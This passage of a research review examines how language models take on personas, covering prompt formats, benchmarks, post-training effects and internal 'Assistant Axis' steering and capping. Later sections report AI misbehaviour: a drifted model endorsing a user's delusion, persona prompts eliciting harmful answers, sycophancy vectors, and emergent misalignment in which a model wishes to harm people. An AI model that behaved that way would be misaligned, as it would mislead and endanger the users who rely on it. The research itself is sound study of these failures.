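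Miehling and colleagues concluded that prompting could move these models only within a limited region around their defaults. The models may have moved further in the negative direction partly because they had more room there. An average negative index of 0.56 requires an average baseline of at least 0.56 on the scale, which leaves at most 0.44 in the positive direction.

### The same persona in different words

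A score depends on how the prompt assigns the persona as well as on the model. Lutz and colleagues reviewed 47 earlier papers and found nine common ways to assign a demographic persona, which combine three formats with three ways of conveying identity. The prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or present an interview in which the persona has already stated her identity. In each format, the identity can be conveyed by a plain description, labelled categories or a name such as "Ms. Hernandez".

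The interview format worked best overall. It reduced OLMo-2-7B's survey distance from about 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt described the identity explicitly, but made no difference when the prompt used a name. The effect on free text was far larger. Although all the prompts were in English, almost 99% of OLMo-2-32B's self-descriptions as various Hispanic personas were in another language with the plain third-person prompt, compared with none with the interview format.

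Introducing personas by name reduced stereotyped wording, but the models sometimes mistook surnames common among Black Americans for French ones, and one persona became a history enthusiast from Paris. Any report on whether a model can represent Hispanic women should therefore say how the prompt introduced them.

### Predictable in one model, different in the next

Zhou and colleagues tested how far such measurements carry over. They wrote 287 one-sentence statements covering 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality and hobbies. They used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pairing a base model with its post-trained version.

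Let x be the log-odds shift that an attribute causes in the base model and y the shift it causes after post-training. The simplest prediction uses one multiplier for everything, ŷ = gx. A richer one gives every attribute a its own multiplier for each type of question b (opinions, decisions and social judgments), so that ŷ = g_ab·x. The team fitted both on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones with

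Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

weighted so that each category of attribute counts equally. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect at all scores 0.

A single multiplier scored between 0.62 and 0.79, so much of a chat model's response to a persona can be predicted from its base model. Separate multipliers did better in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was statistically reliable in only two, OLMo-3 (0.031) and Qwen2.5 (0.013). In OLMo-3, the typical error fell from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds, about 4%. Post-training therefore does more than scale every effect by the same factor, but the additional change is small. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender for all three question types.

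Most of this reshaping happened while the models learned from example answers. In the three models that Zhou and colleagues followed through training, using one multiplier to predict the change at that stage gave an error 63% to 97% as large as assuming no change. In the next stage, when the models learned from preferences between answers, the multiplier's error was only 22% to 31% as large.

The detailed pattern of multipliers was of little use for other models. Zhou and colleagues took the multipliers from one pair and applied them to another, adjusting only their overall strength. In 40 of 42 transfers, the prediction was worse than with a single multiplier fitted to the new pair, and in 29 it was significantly worse. With a second adjustable number, no transfer was significantly worse, but the median gain was only 0.0003, and any apparent success came from recalibrating on the new model.

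One chat model's shifts, after a single rescaling, partly predicted another's. The median Q² was 0.47, which is well above zero but not high enough for the prediction to replace measuring the new model.

Rewording changed the measured effects even within a single model. In Qwen3, the original effects predicted those under the new wording with a Q² of only 0.28. Multiplying them all by one number raised this to 0.81, so the wording had mostly changed how strongly the model responded. In OLMo-3, a single multiplier left Q² at 0.70, while a separate multiplier for each attribute raised it to 0.75. In all six models tested, separate multipliers gave better predictions than the unadjusted effects.

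Other changes had less effect. The multipliers often remained useful when only the sample questions in the prompt changed, and a pattern from one country setting helped to predict others in all five models tested. Where a new measurement is necessary, asking 64 questions for every attribute takes about 36,700 prompts for each version of a model pair's prompt.

A trait can also have much less effect in a long persona than in a short one. When Zhou and colleagues changed one trait inside a full profile, its effect in base models was only 2% to 10% as large as in a one-sentence persona. In base Qwen2.5, a common low-precision number format caused a discrepancy larger than the effect. A strong response to "you accept moderate risk" is therefore weak evidence that risk tolerance will affect the model's responses when a page-long persona also covers family, job and hobbies.

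### Why the more responsive model can fit people worse

It would be convenient if the model that reacted most to personas also represented people best. Zhou and colleagues tested this on American survey data by choosing between versions of a model in two ways, once by responsiveness and once by agreement with people. They scored agreement with cross entropy,

L = −[h ln p + (1 − h) ln(1 − p)]

where h is the share of a group that chose an answer and p is the model's probability for it. Lower is better, and confident errors are very costly.

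In six of eight comparisons, the more responsive version fitted people worse. The largest increase in loss was 1.41 nats (the unit of cross entropy with natural logarithms), in a test of Qwen2.5 on eleven kinds of group. For comparison, always predicting 50/50 gives a loss of 0.693 nats. But the more responsive version was always the post-trained one, so these comparisons can't show that responsiveness itself does harm.

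Temperature calibration removed nearly all of the extra loss. It divides every log odds by the same positive number T, chosen using human answers. Suppose 70% of young people and 55% of old people support the ban, while the model gives 98% and 99%. The model's figures are far too extreme, and the average loss is 1.63. With T = 10, they become about 60% and 61%, and the loss falls to 0.67.

The model still predicts that older people are the keener group, because dividing two numbers by the same positive T can bring them closer together but never swap their order. Calibration therefore corrects overconfidence but not a mistake about which group is keener.

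In the real data, calibration cut the penalty for choosing the responsive version to at most 0.005 nats. To test whether models order groups correctly, Zhou and colleagues split the survey respondents in half and used one half to select 141 clear differences, for instance between people who attend religious services often and those who seldom do. In the other half, 95% of these differences had the same direction. The post-trained models got the direction right 57% to 70% of the time, where chance is 50%, and three of the seven were not reliably better than chance. Base models did about as badly, so post-training did not create the problem.

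Even after calibration, the models closed only 12% to 29% of the gap between a 50/50 guess and a perfect match. Persona prompts helped a little, beating the same prompts without the group attribute. These results come from small models choosing between two answers, and the surveys cover only the United States.

### Judge models as instruments

Researchers usually use a judge model to assess free-text answers when there are thousands of them. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with crowdworkers at judging whether 1,200 statements supported the assigned stance, and found an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.3%. This score makes GPT-4 look better than it is, because most of the statements did support the stance. If 85 of 100 did, a judge that approved everything would have an F1 of 92%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, is more informative, and it was still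 high at 0.808. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers mostly disagreed about statements that barely touched on the stance or mentioned both sides.

So a strong judge model can decide which of two opposing stances a sentence supports, but broader ratings are riskier. In *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulates household finances with synthetic personas, six people rated 100 written persona descriptions on five qualities, from 1 to 5. Two judge models, DeepSeek Flash and GLM Flash, each came within one point of the human average on 94% of the scores.

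The team then planted errors in the descriptions. When information was missing, GLM lowered the relevant score in all 24 cases and DeepSeek in only 2. GLM reacted to at least 95.8% of each kind of error. DeepSeek did best with contradictions, but reacted to only 76% of them.

Both judges could pass the first test because the original descriptions were nearly all good. People gave coverage the top mark of 5 in 591 of 600 ratings, so a judge that always gave a 5 would have agreed with them almost perfectly. Planting known errors is therefore a better test of a judge than measuring its agreement with people on good work. These judges rated descriptions rather than conversations, but a judge that overlooks a missing income could well overlook a missing motive in a villain's speech.

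A persona score from a judge model is also hard to interpret without the exact criterion the judge was given. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a medical example from Vachhani and colleagues, who ran one judge twice on the same 100 clinical notes. Changing what counted as an invented claim lowered the measured error rate from 35.2% to 9.1%.

Researchers can use yes-or-no questions or answer probabilities instead of judges, but Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that forced answers may poorly predict what a model writes freely. Zhou and colleagues checked part of their survey result by sampling 64 short answers per condition. In the three models where this worked, the more responsive version still matched people less closely.

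### What a high score establishes

The first measure may be enough for a novelist who wants a model to play a villain. But a planner who uses a model to simulate residents needs its survey answers to be close to those of real residents and to rank groups in the right order.

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| High share of supporting statements | The model argues for the assigned stance | That the persona caused it, or that the text sounds like the group |
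| Large shift in log odds | The attribute changes the model's preference | That real people differ in the same direction, or that the effect survives new wording |
| Small distance from a survey | The answers divide roughly as the group's do | That the persona produced the match, or that the model can predict individuals |
| High steerability index | The model moved from its default toward the requested end | That its free text follows, or that it resembles real people with the trait |

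## Do more capable models take on personas better?

Many of the failures described so far occurred in small or old models. If models take on personas better as they become more capable, those failures will largely disappear without special effort. People who expect this usually think it will come from better instruction following and broader knowledge.

Most personas are given as instructions, so a model that follows its system prompt poorly may ignore the persona or drop it partway through a conversation. Because post-training rewards models for following instructions, a model with more or better post-training should stay in character longer.

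Knowledge matters because a short description leaves the model to fill in most of the persona's views from its training. A model that has learned more about nurses, Canada and 60-year-olds should make a better guess at how a 60-year-old Canadian nurse ranks work against leisure. However, *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou et al., 2026) points out that a thin description can still give too little information to determine the answer.

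### Predicting how groups answer

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict human answers from 20 datasets. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality questionnaires, with participants from more than 130 countries. In 7,167 test cases the model had to predict the answers of everyone in a study, and in another 6,343 it had to predict the answers of one group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

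The score compares the model's predicted shares Q with the human shares P and with a uniform guess U, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose again that residents split 50-30-20 between a full car ban, exemptions and no change. The uniform guess is 0.167 away from the residents. A model that predicts 60%, 25% and 15% is 0.10 away and scores 40. A model that puts everything on the full ban scores −200. (The published scores divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because a question on which people split evenly would put a zero in the denominator.)

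Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.80, meaning its error was about 40% lower than that of a uniform guess. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed with about 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. All 45 date from 2025 or earlier, so the top score is probably out of date.

Within a family of models, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so each doubling in size added a similar number of points. The chat versions of Qwen2.5 scored −12.0 at 3 billion parameters, 23.8 at 32 billion and 27.6 at 72 billion. That is about 10 points per doubling between 3 and 32 billion parameters but only about 3 between 32 and 72 billion, so the gains may already have been shrinking.

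Giving models more computation at answer time did not consistently help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens before answering, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when the prompt told it to think step by step. Two other models gained slightly, by 1.2 and 0.3 points. Hu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that explicit reasoning makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer such questions by rule of thumb.

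Across eight of the models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects, 0.79 with a test of instruction following, and only 0.48 with competition mathematics. This fits the idea that knowledge matters most. But with so few models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.79 would run from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the data can't establish that knowledge matters more than instruction following.

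The method also favours knowledge about a group, which a model can have without being able to impersonate the group's members. Chat models estimated percentages for the whole group, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another, rather than answering as individual people. This format was chosen because it gave much better results than reading off the probabilities of the models' answers.

Even the best models often predicted answers worse than a uniform guess would on questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others), and on ratings of jokes. They did better on stated opinions than on choices between gambles. Asking about a specific group instead of the general population lowered the scores of five leading models by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The average loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, compared with 1.2 for men and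 women. These figures probably overstate the usual difficulty, because the team chose questions on which groups differed strongly.

### Which abilities predict good simulation?

The models in SimBench differ in training data, design and post-training as well as in size. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) removes most of those differences by evaluating 85 base models that share one architecture and were trained on the same body of web text. These models differ only in size and in training compute, which ranges from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

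The models faced three tasks. They predicted how narrowly defined groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, what participants chose in psychology experiments, and how Americans in a long-running study answered in 2019, given their answers since 1986. If L is a model's error and C the computation used to train it, the team fitted

log L ≈ β log C + α

where a negative β means that the error falls as computation grows. The line explained 97% of the variation in error for the psychology experiments, 88% for the long-running study and 85% for the values survey. Nobody had trained these models to simulate people, so the skill came from predicting web text.

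Ziems and colleagues used 35 openly available base models with up to 70 billion parameters to study which abilities correlate with good simulation. For Canadian opinions, models that scored higher on two tests of common sense had lower error, with absolute correlations of 0.78 and 0.73. The correlations were weaker for multi-step reasoning (0.42) and programming (0.38). In one experiment on learning from rewards, the correlation was 0.80 for general knowledge and 0.38 for instruction following.

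So knowledge and common sense predict simulation quality much better than programming does, and a focus on coding is unlikely to produce better simulated voters. The low figure for instruction following is harder to interpret, because base models haven't been trained to follow instructions and so can't be used to measure how much that training contributes.

The benefit also varies across populations. General ability explained 60% of the variation in how well the 35 models simulated Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. Ziems and colleagues counted mentions of each region's ten largest cities in a sample of web text and found that general ability predicted simulation quality better for regions whose cities came up more often (a rank correlation of 0.8). This is probably because even a model that reasons well can't infer the opinions of people in Myanmar from text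 that hardly mentions the country.

But the same paper contains evidence that under-represented groups do gain from scale. In the 85 controlled models, the error for Myanmar fell steadily as computation grew, and extending that line suggests that 83 times as much computation would bring the error close to zero. The line can't continue indefinitely, because this kind of error cannot be negative. More web text may help with Myanmar, while some other things that raise benchmark scores, such as synthetic training data, may not. In that case, the gap between Canada and Myanmar could widen even as models improve on both.

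In about a third of the psychology experiments, scale seemed unlikely to improve predictions much. These experiments include choices that depend on a person's attitude to risk, and a task in which people use what they learned about one reward to guess another. The team took the five experiments where scale seemed least likely to help and trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on human data from them. Larger models did significantly better on only one of the five. Forecasts of individual lives also improved slowly with scale. The best model predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly, and the fitted trend implies that five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computation.

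### Acting in character

A model can know what vegans eat and still order beef lasagne when playing a vegan. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested how current models act in character as agents that operate websites and desktop software.

Each system prompt describes an invented person with hundreds of attributes, which might include a vegan diet. The task is an ordinary errand, such as getting dinner, and does not mention the trait. The model does the same errand in four settings. It picks dishes in a questionnaire, chats with an assistant that keeps suggesting salmon, orders from a mock restaurant website, and uses a desktop ordering app. A program then checks the order for animal products. Programs make 78.5% of the benchmark's checks, and a judge model makes the rest, mostly in the chats.

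The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Since the people are invented, it measures persona fidelity, not human fidelity. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed completely.

| Model | One trait tested | Several traits tested | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.4 | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6 | 69.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 63.9 | 74.0 |
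| Claude Opus 5 | 85.4 | 64.7 | 74.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.0 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.0 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.7 | 82.8 | 84.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude from a set of cases that persona adherence is largely independent of general competence. In one case, models had to choose apps for a new device while playing a persona sceptical of social media. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed the setup without trouble but installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps. GPT-6 Sol, which ranks below both overall, chose an encrypted notes app and a weather tool.

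Another kind of failure has been called capability intrusion, in which a model fails to hold back an ability that its persona lacks. For example, a model playing an elementary school pupil spontaneously solves a problem with formal algebra. Asked to divide 12 sweets so that one friend gets twice as many as the other, a child would probably try a few numbers, whereas the model might write x + 2x = 12. The model's reasoning is correct but out of character. Post-training makes this failure more likely because it rewards correct and helpful answers in almost every context. Greater knowledge can therefore make a model worse at playing a child, even though it helps the model play a professor.

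"Largely independent" is too strong for the results as a whole. The paper does not report a correlation between adherence and competence, and on its leaderboard the stronger and newer models within a family usually adhere better. For example, GPT-6 Sol beat GPT-6 Luna in all twelve comparisons when the team ran both models three times in each setting. The cases show that competence is not sufficient for adherence, which is a weaker claim than independence. Capability and rank do diverge somewhat between companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked first at about a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's cost per task.

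In the table, the pass rate on single traits hardly changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, while the rate on several traits at once rose by 17 points. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are likewise almost level on single traits but 11 points apart on several. Newer models seem to have improved more at acting on many details of a person at once than at acting on any one of them. Weaker models could score low on several traits even if the traits don't interfere with each other, because a model that passes each of three independent checks 74% of the time will pass all three only about 41% of the time.

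Stronger models' performance also dropped less under pressure. On 140 errands that six OpenAI models attempted in every setting, GPT-6 Astra did as well in the chat as in the questionnaire, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 15.7 points lower in the chat. Both were still inconsistent across settings. Astra passed at least 80% of the errands in each setting but only 64.3% in all four, and Luna passed 37.9% in all four. Some of these failures, particularly in the desktop apps, may come more from clicking the wrong button than from failing to keep to the persona.

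### The model behind the persona

A model that passes a check on what is in the shopping basket may still keep some of its own manner. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a simulated social network to measure how much. They took 43 personas from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and gave each model a persona's name, biography and up to five earlier posts. Five open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters took turns playing the personas, so that different models played the same persona.

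The simulations produced 145,090 posts and comments. A simple classifier using only words, word pairs and short strings of letters identified the persona behind a text 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. The same technique identified the underlying model 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 90% of the time for personas absent from its training data. GLM-4, for example, tended to use phrases such as "resonates deeply" whatever its persona.

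Choosing among 43 personas is much harder than choosing among five models, so these two percentages are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is to average all the texts one model wrote in one persona, then find the most similar average. In 92% of cases, that average came from the same model in a different persona.

The personas clearly affected the text, but the models affected it more. The persona figure measures how distinguishable the personas are rather than how faithfully the models played them. A character whose biography mentions the agent economy will write about it, and a classifier can identify the persona from that topic even if the voice is wrong.

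The five models are similar in size, but recovery of the persona ranged from 9 times chance with Qwen to 22 times chance with Gemma. Gemma was also one of the two models that the classifier identified most easily, so a model can have a strong style of its own and still play distinct personas. The models' styles also affected the simulation, where the same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when Magistral played it than when gpt-oss did. A researcher studying how an invented community behaves could easily mistake such an effect for a result about the characters.

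### What post-training adds and removes

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models often do worse than their base versions when they have to learn a person's outlook from examples. Being good at following instructions is therefore not enough for every kind of persona task.

They separate two uses of examples in a prompt. One is to bring out an ability the model already has, as when three translated sentences show it that the task is translation, which has a right answer. The other is to show the model how a particular person judges things, as when three of that person's politeness ratings are given so that it can predict the next one. If the person rated a message full of swearing "very polite", the model has to override its prior expectations to predict the next rating. They call this ability in-context steerability.

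The tests used tasks from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, ratings of offensive language and random draws, and compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. On ordinary tests of ability, post-training improved results in 8 of 24 comparisons and worsened them in 2.

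*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), the dissertation that includes this work, found that a person's own past ratings predicted new ones best. A short written summary of the values behind those ratings kept over 70% of the useful information, and demographic details held the least. Post-training therefore weakens a model's use of such examples, which would let it represent one particular shop owner rather than shop owners in general.

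The chat versions were also worse at matching how a population's answers divide, as the roadmap to pluralistic alignment had found with older models. One of Sorensen's examples is a survey question from Japan on whether work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real answers was 0.13 for base Gemma and 0.57 for the chat version, which put nearly all its probability on one option. The chat version was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven datasets and three model families. The table shows the divergence on 1,000 questions from international opinion surveys.

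| Model family | Base | Chat | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Base models, however, often fail to do what the prompt asks. The divergence figures don't reflect this because the team discarded invalid answers before comparing. On 22 open-ended tasks where the models were given only a description, less than 20% of the base models' answers were valid, compared with over 70% for the chat models. But the chat models repeated themselves so much that Gemma gave only about six different valid answers in 100 attempts.

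Hu and colleagues found both effects in one experiment. They compared 13 base models with their chat versions on questions sorted by how much people disagreed, from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). Where people mostly agreed, post-training added up to 40 points to the score. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 0.8. The car ban's 50-30-20 split would rate 0.94, so a base model would probably predict the residents' answers better. Using a statistical decomposition, the team estimated that post-training added 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction following, and that the narrower spread of answers it produces took away 1.74 points.

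Post-training helped in SimBench but hurt in the *Spectrum Tuning* experiments. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked the questions. The chat models in SimBench stated percentages, while those in *Spectrum Tuning* had to produce individual answers at the right frequencies. A chat model may be able to report that 20% of residents want no change, yet almost never give that answer when simulating a resident. The planner is therefore safer asking such a model for an estimate than polling 1,000 simulated residents. However, the base models in SimBench did not state percentages, so the decomposition mixes the effects of training and question format.

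Nobody has established why the narrowing happens. Hu and colleagues point to the training objectives. Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for assigning low probability to anything people write, whereas preference learning rewards answers that score well, and a model can get a high score by giving the same highly rated answer every time. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may also create expectations too strong for a few examples to override, or focus too much on tasks with a single correct answer.

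The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains the base model on 38,800 sequences. Each sequence describes a task and then lists many answers to it, such as one person's replies to a series of survey questions. The model learns only from its predictions of the answers. Many different answers could come first, so it does best by spreading probability over all the plausible ones. It then narrows the range as it is given more of that person's replies.

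On datasets not seen in training, the tuned models fit human answers or other target distributions as well as the base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, better in 10 and worse in 1. Steerability improved less. On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models were more accurate than the base models in 3 of 15 comparisons, equally accurate in 10 and less accurate in 2. The tuned version of Gemma produced 40 different valid answers, compared with about 6 from the chat version. However, the tuned models still did worse than chat models on general benchmarks and often failed to follow precise instructions, such as to reply in five words.

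Sorensen and colleagues think that being a good assistant and representing many people may conflict so much that each job needs its own model. They recommend base models when a well-calibrated match to a particular user matters. That advice is hard to follow with the most capable commercial systems, since companies often do not give customers access to the base model.

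## What changes inside a model when it plays a role?

Most research on what changes inside a model when it plays a role uses open models, whose activations anyone with the hardware can record. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues recorded activations from three open models well below the current frontier (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) while the models played 275 roles, such as lawyer, gamer, oracle and ghost.

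### How 1,200 answers become one vector

Every role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The team wanted questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model then separated the answers in which the model had fully become the character from those in which it played along while still identifying as an AI. The team discarded answers that fit neither group.

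To get a vector for each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's activations at a middle layer over every token of the remaining answers. Because the model answered the same questions in every role, the differences between role vectors should come mostly from the characters rather than the topics. If the model played a role fully in some answers and partly in others, they computed two vectors for that role, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

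The team used principal component analysis to find the main differences among these vectors. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions were enough to account for 70% of the variation among roles.

The first direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards, ghosts and leviathans, to roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant. It was nearly the same in all three models, with the positions of roles along it correlating at above 0.92 between models. The default assistant sat almost at the end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where the two most extreme roles mark 0 and 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine directions. So characters in these models differ most in how much they resemble the assistant, although a list with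 fewer fantastical characters might have produced a different first direction.

For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction that points much the same way, the Assistant Axis:

v = mean activation (default assistant) − mean of the fully played role vectors

The projection of an activation h onto this axis, written ⟨h, v⟩, measures how assistant-like the model's state is at that moment. Even all the persona directions together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 answers to ordinary chat messages. Most of the rest probably reflects the text's topic and sentence structure.

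### Pushing a model out of its usual character

A direction can correlate with a behaviour without causing it, so the team also used activation steering to push the models along the axis. They tested 50 roles near the assistant's end, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally play while calling themselves language models. After a moderate push away from that end, the models more readily took on another identity. When Qwen played an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after the push it said it was born in São Paulo. Much stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose regardless of the role.

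Pushing the models toward the assistant's end had the opposite effect. They gave fewer harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a villainous persona, usually by redirecting the reply to something harmless instead of refusing.

The axis also affects base models. Lu and colleagues took it from post-trained models, applied it to two base models, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When the researchers pushed the base models toward the assistant end, the completions more often described therapists and consultants and less often gave a religious purpose. The assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining, and post-training adds details such as being an AI.

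### How much of the assistant remains

The axis doesn't show whether a persona replaces the assistant or builds on it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and checked their main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few "features" from a very large set. Many features match something recognisable, such as teaching or offering help.

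The model answered emotional messages as itself and as four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories with their own characters. Features that produce the assistant's habits, such as asking whether it can help, were active on average in 82% of the default assistant's samples and 57% of the personas', but almost never in the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of the assistant that a story character lacks. Part of this difference may come from the test itself, since comfort is a more natural response to an angry or frightened message than to a request for a story.

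The personas add a state that the team calls immersive simulation mode. One of its features was active in 4% of samples for the default assistant, 45% for the teacher, whose manner is closest to the assistant's, and at least 97% for the janitor, the robot and the dog. Suppressing this feature made the model sound like an assistant trying to portray a character, while strengthening it made the character more vivid.

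### Conversations that cause drift

Immersion began in 4% of the samples even though nobody had asked for a character. The share rose to 23% when users expressed stress and 16% when they expressed anger. Some replies were oddly theatrical, with stage directions. In longer conversations, Gemma switched into this state at once, while Llama entered it over several turns.

How far a model's persona drifts along the Assistant Axis also depends on the subject of the conversation. Lu and colleagues tested three models without assigning them a persona, using other AI models to play the users. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the assistant's usual position in coding and writing tasks, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three models and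 all three simulated users, but the team did not test it with real people.

During drift, the model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model in its assistant role, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience or stop "performing" moved it away. A model that has drifted can therefore return to the assistant role. In one test, Qwen began in the role of a broker of inside information and returned to the assistant's range after a run of practical questions.

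Distance from the assistant persona is a risk factor for harm, but a distant persona isn't necessarily harmful. The further a model's first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. In one conversation where Qwen drifted from the assistant persona, it told a user "You're not losing touch with reality" after the user became convinced that Qwen was a new kind of mind and mentioned that relatives were worried.

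The finding that coding keeps a model stable may hold only for short chats. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied real sessions with coding agents of up to 9,643 steps. They copied a session at 12 points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was, to avoid disturbing the original. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored how assistant-like the answers were from 0 to 3, and 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

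The two results are compatible, because a model can stay on task and still change its manner. For example, a model might say it had no preferences after filler, but choose Python after hours of debugging. The change usually appeared early and did not grow steadily. Real text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the particular history mattered little. Most of this drift is harmless, but some models that drifted also gave longer answers and broke formatting instructions more often.

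### Keeping a model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift. Constant steering would distort every answer, so their method, activation capping, intervenes only when the model strays too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest projection allowed and v has length 1. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 13, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 6, the minimum is −4, so the system adds 4v and the projection returns to 10. The team set τ near the default assistant's average and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

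They tested it on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Before capping, these prompts had produced harmful answers 65% to 88% of the time, so a rate of 75% would fall to about 30%. The team picked the layers and threshold that did best on these tests, so the result is probably somewhat overstated. When they replayed the drifting conversations with the cap in place, Qwen stopped endorsing the user's delusion, and Llama treated suicidal remarks as a sign of serious distress.

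The cap may need adjusting for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English answers do not transfer to other languages.

Good benchmark scores can also hide damage to a model's writing. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two small models toward and away from six traits. For five of the six, scores on a standard knowledge test hardly changed, even when the steering was strong enough to make the models' writing incoherent. A test of instruction following also didn't detect the early stages of this decline. Lu and colleagues relied partly on these two kinds of test. Capping is a gentler intervention than constant steering, but someone still has to read the capped model's output to check for similar damage.

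### Vectors for single traits

The Assistant Axis covers only one kind of difference between characters. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues had already found directions for particular traits, including evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. Like other steering directions, these persona vectors are differences between average activations. According to Izawa and colleagues, the contrast comes from having the model answer 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one prompt encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the entire process can run automatically from a plain description of the trait.

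Developers can steer a model with these vectors or just monitor the projections for warning signs. They can steer it only so far from a bad trait, because pushing too hard in either direction makes the text incoherent. Izawa and colleagues reduced the damage by steering only three attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another.

Chen and colleagues also found that the same vectors respond to prompts, examples and further training. Prompting a model to play an evil character and training it on data that makes it evil therefore seem to affect some of the same internal mechanisms.

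### From bad advice to a malicious character

Training can unintentionally move a model along such directions. In the original experiment on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed a wish to harm or enslave people in conversations unrelated to code.

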